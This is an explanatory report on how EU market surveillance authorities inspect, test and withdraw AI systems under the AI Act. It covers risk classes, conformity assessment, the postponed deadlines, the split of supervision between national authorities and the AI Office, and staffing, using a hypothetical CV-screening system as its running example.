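# How EU market surveillance authorities inspect, test and withdraw AI systems

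## How EU product-safety law works and what the AI Act adds to it

Market surveillance authorities are public bodies that check products already on sale in the European Union. They can ask a company for its technical file, test samples in a laboratory, and order the company to withdraw an unsafe product from sale or recall it from buyers. Each member state has at least one authority, and many divide the work among several by type of product. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, gives these authorities the same task for AI systems. It takes a model of regulation that the EU already used for toys, lifts and medical devices and extends it to software, including software that scores people.

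### The model for ordinary products

The model is the New Legislative Framework, which grew out of a 1985 reform in which EU legislators stopped writing detailed technical specifications into law and left them to standards bodies. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, traces the present version to two laws that the EU adopted on the same day in 2008. Decision 768/2008 sets out model provisions for legislators to use in each new product law, so that the laws on toys and lifts, for example, share definitions and procedures. Regulation 765/2008 covered accreditation (the public control of the bodies that test and certify products) and, at first, market surveillance. In 2019 legislators moved market surveillance into its own law, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, usually known as the Market Surveillance Regulation, which has applied since July 2021.

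EU product-safety law starts by setting only the results a product must achieve, known as the essential requirements. For example, under the Low Voltage Directive (2014/35/EU), which covers most mains-powered household goods, an electric kettle must protect its user from electric shock and must not reach dangerous temperatures. The directive does not specify how thick the insulation should be or what should happen when the kettle boils dry.

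A harmonised standard, a technical document written by a European standards body, provides that detail through test methods and measurable limits. Once the Commission has cited the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, a manufacturer who follows it gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities initially assume the kettle meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The manufacturer may ignore the standard, but must then show in another way that the kettle is safe.

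The next step is conformity assessment, the check before sale that the product meets the requirements. A kettle manufacturer does this itself by testing the design, compiling a technical file and signing a declaration of conformity. For riskier products, including many medical devices, the manufacturer must go to a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to carry out these assessments.

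The manufacturer may put the CE marking on the product only after this. On a kettle, the marking is the manufacturer's own statement that it has done what the law requires. Shoppers often take it for official approval, but no public official has to have seen the product.

Market surveillance covers products once they are on the market. Under Article 11 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), authorities must check products "on an adequate scale". They start with documents and, where appropriate, go on to physical and laboratory checks of samples. They choose what to check by risk, considering known hazards, the company's past record, consumer complaints and press reports. If a product fails, the authority can require a correction. It can also order a withdrawal, which stops further sales, or a recall, which brings back products that consumers already have.

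Authorities check very few of the products on sale, although the system depends heavily on these checks because it lets most manufacturers assess their own products. According to Ashton, authorities checked 102 products per million EU inhabitants in 2024, up from 82 the year before, and the Commission's annual report on the single market concluded that market surveillance is "insufficient". Electrical appliances made up 11% of the 4,671 alerts for dangerous non-food products in 2025. When authorities looked at toys and small electronic devices on four large online marketplaces in spring 2025, laboratory tests found 84% of products dangerous. They had picked those categories because they expected problems, so the figure does not describe the market as a whole.

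The Commission planned to propose revisions of the 2008 framework and the Market Surveillance Regulation in the third quarter of 2026. Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) described a draft law with a market surveillance fee, liability for online marketplaces and centralised enforcement. Because the AI Act takes its general enforcement powers from the Market Surveillance Regulation, changes to those powers could also apply to AI systems.

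### The AI Act's classes

A software company sells employers a very different product, a system for screening CVs. The system compares each applicant's CV with the job description and with data on past hires, then scores the applicant. The recruiter sees a ranked list and usually reads from the top. The company trained the model itself, runs it on its own servers and updates it every few weeks. Employers use the system through a web browser.

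The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act's current wording. Under Article 3, an AI system is a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The CV screener meets this definition. The software company is its provider because it developed the system and markets it under its own name. Each employer is a deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. Applicants, whom the ranking affects most, have no role in the supply chain.

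What the provider has to do depends on the system's class. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, presents four levels of risk.

The top tier consists of prohibited practices, of which the Commission counts nine. They include social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, applies from 2 December 2026.

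High-risk systems come next, and most of the Act's obligations apply to them. Below them are systems with transparency duties under Article 50. Providers must ensure that people know when they are talking to a machine, and must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and tell people when emotion recognition or biometric categorisation is used on them. The classes can overlap, so a high-risk system that chats with applicants also has the transparency duty. The Act sets almost no specific rules for the remaining systems, which the Commission considers the majority.

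An AI system can become high-risk under the Act in two ways, and the first is through existing product law. Article 6(1) makes a system high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, and that product needs a third-party conformity assessment before sale. The Commission gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery. The 2026 amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, narrowed this route. AI that serves only convenience or performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

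A kettle that used AI to learn its owner's habits would not count as high-risk under the AI Act, because the Low Voltage Directive, which covers kettles, is not in Annex I. A kettle with Wi-Fi falls under the Radio Equipment Directive, which is in the annex, but the amendment excludes products that need an outside assessment solely for reasons such as radio interference.

Annex I also has a Section B, which covers sectors with their own approval systems: cars, trains, aircraft and, since the amendment, machinery. Only parts of the Act apply to these sectors, and its high-risk requirements are to reach manufacturers through each sector's own rules.

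The CV screener takes the other route, through Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services such as credit and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Point 4(a) of the annex covers AI systems for recruitment, in particular those that "analyse and filter job applications" and evaluate candidates. Whether a system is covered depends on its intended purpose, as the provider describes it in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. The same ranking model would fall outside point 4(a) if a provider sold it to sort recipes.

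Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for a human assessment. A provider who relies on the exemption must write down its reasoning and enter the system in a public EU database. The exemption is never available to a system that profiles people. EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, including their performance at work. Scoring applicants on their CVs looks like a clear case, so a vendor should not be able to claim the exemption by arguing that ranking only prepares for a recruiter's final choice.

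### What a high-risk system must meet

The essential requirements for high-risk systems are in Articles 9 to 15:

- **Article 9, risk management:** the provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them to an acceptable level, and repeat the exercise throughout the system's life.
- **Article 10, data:** the data for training, validation and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and the provider must examine them for bias.
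- **Article 11, technical documentation:** before sale the provider must draw up a file on the system's design, data, testing and monitoring, and must then keep it up to date.
- **Article 12, logs:** the system must be able to record events automatically, so that someone can later trace how it worked.
- **Article 13, information for deployers:** the provider must supply instructions that set out the system's purpose, its accuracy and its known limitations.
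- **Article 14, human oversight:** the people in charge of the system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.
- **Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity:** the system must reach an "appropriate" level of all three and perform consistently throughout its lifecycle.

None of these articles sets a numerical limit for how well a system must perform. The Low Voltage Directive does not either, but it is supported by standards with measurable limits, and the equivalent standards for AI are late. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance, but the provider chooses them, and the only condition is that they suit the system's purpose. The Act therefore gives inspectors no pass mark for deciding whether the CV screener is accurate enough or its training data representative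 enough.

Conformity assessment for the CV screener resembles the kettle's. Under Article 43 and Annex VI, as Osborne Clarke reproduce them, the provider carries out an internal control without a notified body. It verifies that its quality management system meets the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that the design process and the plan for monitoring after sale match that documentation. It then signs the declaration of conformity, adds a digital CE marking that users can reach through the interface, and registers the system in the EU database.

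The same applies to every Annex III area except biometrics, where the provider can avoid a notified body only by fully applying harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Annex I products follow the procedure set by the law that covers them.

Self-assessment matters more for AI systems than for products such as kettles. When a notified body examines an AI system under Annex VII, it can obtain full access to the training and test data where relevant, run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it, and, as a last resort, examine the trained model and its parameters. Employers can start using a CV screener before anyone outside the company that provides it has examined it in this way, and a market surveillance authority may well be the first to do so. The Commission can extend third-party assessment to other Annex III systems by a delegated act under Article 43(6).

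### What applies now, and what has to wait

Under the original Act, the Annex III requirements would have applied from 2 August 2026 and those for Annex I products a year later. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, explain that both were postponed because the standards were not ready and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, adds that the Commission had wanted the requirements to apply only after it decided that the standards and compliance tools were available. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. The new dates will therefore hold even if the standards are delayed again, unless legislators amend the Act again.

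| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions; AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models; rules on notified bodies, governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Market surveillance powers; transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition; marking of synthetic content by generators on sale before August 2026 |
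| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for Annex I systems |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

Authorities have had their enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, but legislators designed those powers mainly for the rules on high-risk systems, which do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. For now, authorities can use them to enforce the bans on certain practices, the transparency duties and the AI literacy duty. Inspectors have little to measure under the literacy duty, because the amended Article 4 requires providers and deployers to support their staff's knowledge of AI but not to guarantee any particular level of it. The articles on conformity assessment and registration are formally in force, because they are in Section 5 of the high-risk chapter and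 the amendment postponed only Sections 1 to 3. But they concern high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies a system as high-risk is in Section 1, so it does not apply yet.

Suppose that in early 2027 an authority suspects that the CV screener marks women down. It cannot rely on Article 10 against the provider, because the duty to examine training data for bias does not yet apply. The authority could intervene if the provider added a chatbot that interviewed applicants without disclosing that it was a machine. It might also be able to intervene if the system inferred applicants' emotions from video interviews, depending on whether the ban on emotion recognition in the workplace covers job applicants. Equality law and data protection law apply throughout, though other bodies generally enforce them.

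Many systems will remain outside the requirements even after December 2027. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The prohibitions apply regardless, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

According to recital 39 of the amendment, the relief applies to the type and model. If the provider has lawfully sold one unit before the deadline, it may keep selling units of the same design without additional obligations. So if one private employer starts using the CV screener in November 2027, another can sign up in 2029 and receive a system that has never had to meet Articles 9 to 15. This gives providers a reason to launch before the deadline and leave the design unchanged afterwards.

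The relief is easy to apply to a machine with a model number, but harder to apply to a web service that changes every few weeks, because the authority has to work out which version the provider sold first and whether later updates add up to a significant change. Recital 177 of the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", meaning one that the provider did not plan for in its first conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A system that came to market under the relief had no first conformity assessment, so there is nothing to check the first of those conditions against. Retraining the CV screener on a new year of hiring data could change its rankings a good deal without changing its architecture or purpose, and it is unclear whether that would end the relief.

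A machine-learning system such as the CV screener is harder to inspect than a kettle for four reasons. First, an engineer chooses the temperature at which a kettle switches off, and an inspector can find it in the drawings. The screener's criteria emerge from training data, and even its developers may not know them. The European Commission accepts that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a particular decision. Second, the provider keeps changing the screener, whereas a kettle is finished when it leaves the factory. This fits poorly with a framework that, as Ashton notes, concentrates on the moment of first sale. Third, an authority can buy a kettle and boil it dry in a laboratory, but the screener runs only on the provider's servers, and a customer gets only a login. Fourth, an applicant who drops to 180th place because of her sex or age will probably never discover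 that her rights were harmed, while someone burned by a kettle knows immediately.

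## Which authority is responsible for which AI system

Different authorities supervise different AI systems in the EU. Responsibility for the CV screener depends on who built the model inside it. For other systems, it can depend on the product that contains them, the sector that uses them, or whether the user is a public body. The provider and the deployer of the same system may also answer to different authorities. Articles 70, 74 and 75 of the AI Act set out these rules, and the 2026 amendment rewrote much of Article 75.

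### What each member state must set up

Under Article 70, each member state must designate at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors notified bodies. These authorities must work independently and impartially, and the state must give them adequate money, staff and equipment. Governments otherwise have a wide choice of which bodies to designate. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks how countries implement the Act, Cyprus gave every role to its Commissioner of Communications, while Finland divided the work among existing bodies such as its energy authority and its medicines agency.

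A state with several market surveillance authorities must name one of them as its single point of contact, a mostly clerical job. In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur holds this post. Its page *Single Point of Contact* explains that the contact point keeps the list of which authority is responsible for what, handles messages from the AI Office and other countries, and files reports that the other authorities do not file themselves.

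### High-risk systems with a reserved supervisor

Article 74 limits which authority a government can choose for some high-risk systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 74*, an annotated copy of the law, sets out four such cases.

**Products (Article 74(3)).** If a high-risk system is part of a product under Section A of Annex I, such as a lift, a toy or a medical device, the authority that already checks the product also checks the AI. A member state may pick another authority "in appropriate circumstances" if it ensures coordination with the usual one. If the product law has an equivalent procedure for dangerous products, the authority follows it instead of the AI Act's.

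**Finance (Article 74(6) and (7)).** The financial supervisor is responsible for high-risk systems that banks, insurers and other regulated firms sell or use, but only if the system is directly connected with a financial service. A bank's credit-scoring system meets this condition, but its CV-screening system presumably does not, because hiring staff is not a financial service. Member states may depart from this rule. Supervisors of banks in the euro area's common supervision system should report relevant information to the European Central Bank.

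**Policing, migration, justice and elections (Article 74(8)).** For AI systems used in these areas, and for biometric systems that serve the same purposes, the state must choose as supervisor either its data protection authority or another body that meets the independence conditions of the EU directive on data protection in policing. Article 74(8) has no exception for "appropriate circumstances". The rule is probably this strict because the state itself uses these systems on people, so a supervisor that took orders from a minister would be checking its own government. Supervision must not interfere with the judicial work of courts.

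**EU bodies (Article 74(9)).** The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' own privacy regulator, is responsible for AI that these institutions use, except AI that the Court of Justice uses in its judicial work. If the European Parliament used the CV screener to hire staff, the Supervisor would oversee it.

Apart from the rule on EU bodies, these provisions cover only high-risk systems. Each state decides which body is responsible for the rules that authorities can already enforce.

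### Machinery

This arrangement does not cover products in Section B of Annex I, which include machinery since the amendment moved it there from Section A. For high-risk AI in Section B products, Article 2(2) excludes Article 74 and applies little more than the classification rule, a rule on real-world testing and the Act's final provisions.

A factory robot might have an AI system that stops the arm when a worker comes close. Under the original AI Act, the machinery authority would have checked that system against Articles 9 to 15. The same authority will now check it under the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230. The Commission must add AI requirements to that regulation through delegated acts that apply by 2 August 2028. Those requirements must reflect the AI Act's essential requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports.

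The European Parliament and Council wanted to avoid two overlapping laws while keeping the level of protection consistent. The requirements may well be equivalent, but inspectors may have different powers. Article 74 of the AI Act gives special rights of access to training data and source code, and the delegated acts do not have to copy that article. A machinery inspector will therefore probably have only the general powers in the Market Surveillance Regulation.

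### What the AI Office supervises

The Commission was already the only enforcer of the rules on general-purpose AI models. Under the amended Article 75(1), its AI Office also has exclusive competence over two groups of AI systems:

- systems based on a general-purpose AI model, if the same provider, or companies in the same corporate group, developed both the model and the system
- systems that constitute, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine, meaning one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act

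The European Parliament and Council justified this arrangement on grounds of coherence. The Commission supervises the models and enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, so it can look at model, system and platform together. According to the recitals, the starting point for AI inside a platform is the risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act. If a system in either group needs an outside assessment before sale, the AI Office is also responsible for that assessment, which notified bodies carry out on its behalf.

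Article 75(1) leaves four kinds of system with national authorities even when one company built both the model and the system:

- AI related to products under any of the laws in Annex I
- AI in critical infrastructure, which is point 2 of Annex III
- AI that police forces, border authorities or financial institutions provide themselves, in the last case only if it is directly connected with a financial service
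- AI for the administration of justice, which is part of point 8 of Annex III

Biometric systems have no exception of their own. Some law-firm summaries describe the second exception as biometrics, but biometrics is point 1 of Annex III, as recital 43 of the amendment confirms. The AI Office therefore supervises a company that builds a biometric categorisation system on its own general-purpose model. It also supervises a company that builds a tool for influencing voters on its own model, because only the justice half of point 8 is exempt. The exceptions also do not apply to AI inside very large platforms.

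The AI Office has authority over providers, and over deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the provider's group. National authorities are responsible for all other deployers. For example, if a national authority finds signs in an employer's records that a job applicant screening system from a large model developer ranks women lower, it can investigate the employer's use of the system but cannot open a case against the developer.

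It can, however, ask the AI Office to do so if it has "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect an infringement (Article 75(2a)). The request must name the company, describe the facts, identify the provisions at issue and go through the country's single point of contact. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months.

The reply only has to state that the AI Office intends to use its powers, or why it will not. The AI Office therefore has four months to decide whether to act, but no deadline for finishing the case. The article provides no appeal against a refusal. If the AI Office acts, it must report major developments and the outcome to the contact point. It must also notify the national authority before it restricts, withdraws or recalls a system on that country's market.

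### Six systems and their supervisors

Germany's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (official text, Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) makes the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for energy, telecoms, post and railways, the responsible national authority unless the law names another.

| System | Who supervises the provider | Who supervises the deployer in Germany |
|---|---|---|
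| CV screener from a start-up that uses another firm's model | Bundesnetzagentur | Bundesnetzagentur |
| The same screener from the model's own developer | AI Office | Bundesnetzagentur |
| Credit scorer that a bank built for itself | BaFin, the financial supervisor | BaFin (the bank is both) |
| AI in a medical device | Medical device authority | Medical device authority |
| Face recognition that a specialist firm sells to the police | Independent chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur | The chamber for federal police, a state authority for state police |
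| Chatbot that a very large platform built into its own service | AI Office | AI Office (the platform is both) |

**The start-up's CV screener** falls under the national authority because a different company developed its underlying model. Article 74 does not assign recruitment to a specific supervisor, so the default applies. The national authority would also supervise the screener described earlier, because its provider trained the model for that one task and the model is not general-purpose. The AI Office still supervises the developer of the start-up's underlying model, so a fault that began in that model would involve both authorities.

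The model developer's CV screener may do the same thing as the start-up's, but the AI Office supervises its provider, though not the employers who use it. If the developer bought the start-up, the AI Office would probably become responsible for the start-up's product too, because the amendment extended the rule to companies in the same group.

BaFin is responsible for **the bank's credit scorer**. The exception for financial institutions would keep the system with BaFin even if the bank had also built the underlying general-purpose model. German law gives BaFin this role even for banks whose prudential supervisor is the European Central Bank.

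**The medical device** stays with the authority that already checks such devices, whoever built the model, because of the exception for Annex I products.

For **police face recognition** and other AI used in policing and justice, Germany created a three-person chamber instead of choosing its data protection authorities. The members are the Bundesnetzagentur's president and two vice-presidents, who decide by majority and may not take instructions from anyone. Because they also run the agency day to day, the chamber's independence depends on that ban on instructions rather than on separate leadership. State bodies, including state police forces, answer to authorities that each of the 16 federal states designates.

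If the vendor had built the system on its own general-purpose model, a literal reading of Article 75(1) would put the vendor under the AI Office while the police force stayed under national supervision. On that reading, the exception would not apply, because it covers systems that the police "provide" and here they only buy one. The legislators may not have intended this split, since recital 31 is meant to leave areas with specialised supervision to national authorities.

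The AI Office supervises the platform's chatbot, regardless of who made the model. If the platform instead embedded another company's chatbot under that company's name, the AI Office would supervise the chatbot's provider. A national authority would still supervise the platform's own duties under the AI Act, because the platform would be a deployer from a different group.

### How far the member states have got

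Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, and most missed the deadline. In September 2025, the Commission's public list showed a single point of contact for seven countries (Euronews, 2025). *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, counted eight of 27 in March 2026 (Marcelin, 2026). In April, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* still showed eight and marked the designations in Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain as pending.

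That list understates progress. Denmark and Finland had no entry although their laws had named a contact point, and Slovenia was still listed as pending five months after its law took effect. The Future of Life Institute, which counts designations directly, found on 17 June 2026 that nine states had designated both market surveillance and notifying authorities, 12 had done so in part or had a proposal, and six had designated neither: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece. Germany's law took effect six weeks later, which brings the number of states with both to at least ten.

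The law firm CMS gives a much larger number in its article *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*. The article starts from a published list of authorities and includes regulators for 38 categories of product. The figure is better read as a rough upper limit on the bodies that might one day handle an AI case than as a count of working AI regulators.

Besides designating an authority, a state usually has to define the authority's powers and the penalties in national law. Of the 21 states in Cullen International's June survey, *Status of national AI laws across Europe* (2026), only Denmark, Finland, Italy and Slovenia had a national AI law in force.

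| Country | Arrangement | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Bundesnetzagentur by default, plus existing product, financial, media and state authorities | Law in force since 29 July 2026 |
| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency for market surveillance, Agency for Digital Italy as notifying authority | Law in force since 10 October 2025 |
| Ireland | 15 existing bodies, with a minister as contact point | Designated in 2025; a National AI Office was due to take over coordination by August 2026 |
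| Denmark | Agency for Digital Government, Data Protection Authority, Court Administration | Law in force since August 2025, for prohibited practices only |
| Spain | A dedicated AI supervisory agency, with sectoral authorities | Agency founded in 2023; implementing law still a draft in June 2026 |
| France | Existing authorities, with the consumer and fraud directorate coordinating | Legislative proposal in June 2026 |
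| Netherlands | Ten sectoral authorities, with the data protection and digital infrastructure authorities coordinating | Draft law of April 2026 |

The Future of Life Institute lists Denmark among the nine states that had finished, but the Danish newspaper *B.T.* reported in *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) that in August nobody had been made responsible for the transparency rules.

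The Danish law supplementing the AI Act, *Lov om supplerende bestemmelser til forordningen om kunstig intelligens* (Retsinformation, 2025), names three market surveillance authorities, but only for the Act's prohibited practices. The Agency for Digital Government enforces the bans on manipulation and social scoring, among others. The Data Protection Authority enforces the bans on predicting crime by profiling and on sensitive biometric categorisation, and the Court Administration covers the courts' administrative use of AI. A bill covering the rest of the Act lapsed when Denmark held an election in March 2026, and in August the ministry expected to reintroduce it in the coming parliamentary year.

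The Danish system works within its limited task. *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026), a notice from the Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen), announced in September that the agency had completed its first checks on prohibited practices. But there is a gap outside that task, as the chair of Denmark's Data Ethics Council told B.T. that a citizen who finds an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to complain. The AI Office cannot fill this gap completely, because deployers have the duty to disclose deepfakes and most deployers are outside the Office's competence.

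Germany has designated an authority for almost every AI system, but one clause fits poorly with the independence required by Article 70 of the AI Act. If the Bundesnetzagentur suspects that the federal tax or customs administration has broken the Act in tax matters, it may act only with the finance ministry's agreement. If they do not agree by a deadline set by the Bundesnetzagentur, responsibility for the case passes to the ministry, which would then supervise its own administration. Hungary went further and, according to the Future of Life Institute, made its Minister for Enterprise Development the market surveillance authority.

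### Central or national enforcement

The argument for central enforcement is that providers sell the same product across the EU. If a provider sells one CV screener as a web service in 27 countries and each authority interprets "sufficiently representative" training data differently, the provider has to meet 27 versions of the same duty, and applicants in some countries get less protection than in others. Marcelin cites researchers who expect uneven enforcement because the Act still relies mainly on national supervision.

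The problem can arise within one country too. The German AI industry association, KI Bundesverband, warned in *Policy Prompt AI Act* (2026) that a start-up selling AI to schools might have to deal with 16 state authorities. Under the final law, the states still supervise their own public bodies, which include most schools. But according to the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the states may delegate their powers to it. If they all did, the start-up would no longer have to deal with 16 authorities.

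One weakness of central enforcement is that the AI Office's exclusive competence leaves no second authority to act if it is slow or declines a case. The only step a national authority can take regarding the provider is to send a reasoned request and wait up to four months. The AI Office is also part of the Commission, which conducts trade policy with the countries where the largest model developers are based, and Article 70's independence rule was written for national authorities. The next section considers whether the AI Office has enough staff for its larger task.

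Supporters of sectoral enforcement focus on how an AI system is used. An inspector who knows medical devices understands the harm a missed tumour can cause and how doctors work around a bad alarm. The Bundesnetzagentur defends Germany's mixed model by arguing that it gives the work to the authority with the most relevant expertise, lets companies keep their existing contacts, and avoids having two authorities examine the same product. Governments also have a constitutional argument. Stavros Tsiakkouris, a Cypriot official quoted by LexisNexis, argued that each country organises its public bodies differently and that the EU should respect this.

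But authorities that know a sector well may not know machine learning. A lift inspectorate may see a high-risk AI system only once in several years, too rarely to build up any skill in testing one. For this reason the Bundesrat, Germany's upper house, which represents the states, wanted the Bundesnetzagentur to supervise AI in Annex I products too, as it said in its opinion on the draft law, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). Article 74(3) would have allowed this. The final law left supervision with the product authorities and instead set up a centre of AI expertise at the Bundesnetzagentur that they can call on for complex decisions. Machinery authorities can use it as well, although the AI Act's main scheme no longer covers machinery.

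Much of the disagreement over who should supervise AI systems is about where their failures begin. If most begin in the model or its training data, it makes sense for one expert body to examine the model and data once for the whole EU. If most begin in use, for example because an employer feeds a CV screener its own skewed hiring history, the authority needs to be close to the deployer. The amended Act divides the work by corporate structure, which fits neither explanation well. Two identical CV screeners have different supervisors if only one of the vendors also owns the model.

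The delays in designating authorities are a reason against relying on 27 national parliaments. But they are weak evidence of how good enforcement is, and the AI Office has had its new powers over AI systems only since the summer of 2026.

### How the authorities coordinate

The many supervisors coordinate mainly through the European AI Board, which has one representative per member state, with the AI Office and the European Data Protection Supervisor as observers. Market surveillance authorities meet under the Board's framework to exchange expertise and discuss cases. Under Article 74(11), these authorities and the Commission can propose joint investigations into categories of high-risk system that present a serious risk in two or more member states. The AI Office helps to coordinate the investigations.

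Article 74(10) requires each member state to make coordination easier between its AI authorities and those that enforce related law, such as equality or product-safety bodies. In Germany, the centre at the Bundesnetzagentur has this task, and it may set up a joint committee of federal and state authorities. Under the Bundesgesetzblatt text, the centre is to work towards uniform answers to legal questions that affect several sectors, but it is given no power to impose them.

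The AI Board has the same limitation. Marcelin describes its tasks as advisory and coordinating, and contrasts the Act with EU data protection law, where national authorities must handle cross-border cases together under a one-stop-shop procedure. If the Irish authority accepted a vendor's claim that its screener only prepares for a human decision and is therefore not high-risk, and the Dutch authority rejected it, the Board could discuss the question and recommend an answer, but neither authority would have to follow it. The Commission could settle the dispute through the Act's safeguard procedure, but only after one authority had taken a measure against the system and another country or the Commission had objected.

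## Staff, money and technical expertise

The AI Act requires member states to give their authorities enough people and money, but it sets no minimum for either. Germany has planned 43 posts for the Bundesnetzagentur's AI work, about 18 of them for market surveillance. The AI Office in Brussels has more than 140 staff, but its best-known team works on general-purpose models rather than systems such as CV screeners.

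### What Article 70 requires

Under Article 70(3), authorities must have "adequate technical, financial and human resources" and enough staff who are "permanently available". Between them, they must understand AI, data and computing, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and laws. Few inspectors could cover all of these alone, so to examine the CV screener, an authority would want at least a lawyer who knows equality law, a statistician who can tell whether a gap between men's and women's scores could be due to chance, and an engineer who can run the system. Each state must review its needs every year.

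The only formal check on these resources is a report in which each state assesses itself. Article 70(6) required states to tell the Commission by 2 August 2025, and every two years after that, what money and staff their authorities have and whether these are adequate. The Commission passes the reports to the AI Board, which can discuss them and make recommendations. The first reports were due on the same day as the deadline for designating the authorities, which most states missed. The next are due in August 2027, four months before the Annex III requirements start to apply, which leaves little time to hire anyone if the reports reveal a shortage.

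The European Commission could take a state to court over an understaffed authority, but it would have to prove that the staffing was inadequate, and the Act sets no minimum staffing level. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (July 2026), the Commission said only that effective enforcement would depend on states ensuring that their authorities were "adequately resourced".

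### What Germany has planned

In March 2026, the German government sent parliament the bill for its implementing law, which has since been published in the Bundesgesetzblatt. In the bill, it estimated that the Bundesnetzagentur would need 33.2 specialist posts and 9.8 support posts, and put the yearly cost at about €13.5 million until 2028. Four other federal bodies are to get 30.6 posts between them, including 13 at the federal cybersecurity office and 4.6 at the federal data protection commissioner.

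These posts are planned. The ministry responsible for the Bundesnetzagentur's AI work is supposed to fund the agency's posts from its own budget, while the other bodies' posts depend on future budget rounds.

Germany's economy and justice ministries (the Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Klimaschutz and the Bundesministerium der Justiz) had earlier planned 129 posts at the Bundesnetzagentur by 2027, three times the later figure, in an undated first draft of the law, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung*. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the ministries had not yet filled in the needs of the other federal bodies. Recurring costs fell proportionally less than staff, from about €18.4 million to €12.5 million a year. The later bill allows much more money for IT, the regulatory sandbox (a supervised scheme in which companies try out AI systems) and a connection to the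 EU database.

The bill also estimates the hours that each task will take. Counting a full-time year as 1,600 hours, or 200 days of eight hours, the estimates for market surveillance alone work out as follows:

| Who does the work | Hours a year | Full-time posts | Share of hours in the top civil-service grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundesnetzagentur | 28,480 | 18 | 73% |
| BaFin, the financial supervisor | 31,333 | 20 | 99% |
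| The 16 federal states | 275,360 | 172 | 14% |

Over four fifths of the hours fall to the states, mostly to inspectors who already check products such as technical equipment and will now have to check the AI inside them. These inspectors know the products and the companies, but 172 posts across 16 states come to about 11 per state to cover all types of product. Few of the hours are budgeted for the top grade, which normally requires a master's degree, as machine-learning specialists usually have.

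The Bundesnetzagentur's remaining 25 posts are for other tasks. Almost six are for handling complaints, almost six for approving real-world tests of AI systems, four for a coordination centre for all German authorities, and about three for the sandbox. The rest are for work such as fines and supervising notified bodies. Since the hours for all the tasks add up to 43 posts, they seem to include support staff, so the number of people who examine AI systems is probably below 18.

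None of these estimates is very firm. The federal authorities told the government that they had no comparable earlier task to base them on, and the government often declined to give a cost per case because the figure would have looked more precise than it was. The figure for the states is extrapolated from a survey of those that carry out 76.5% of state market surveillance. The bill also predates the 2026 amendment, which postponed some of the authorities' work and removed some. German authorities should therefore have less to do before December 2027 than the government assumed. They could use that time to recruit and train staff if they receive the money before the postponed work begins.

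### The AI Office

The Commission planned for the AI Office to have more than 140 staff when it opened in June 2024, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). The office took roughly two years to reach that number. About six months after the opening, Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted around 85 staff, only about 30 of them working on the AI Act. By autumn 2025 the office had more than 125, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen has since told Parliament that it employs more than 140, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*.

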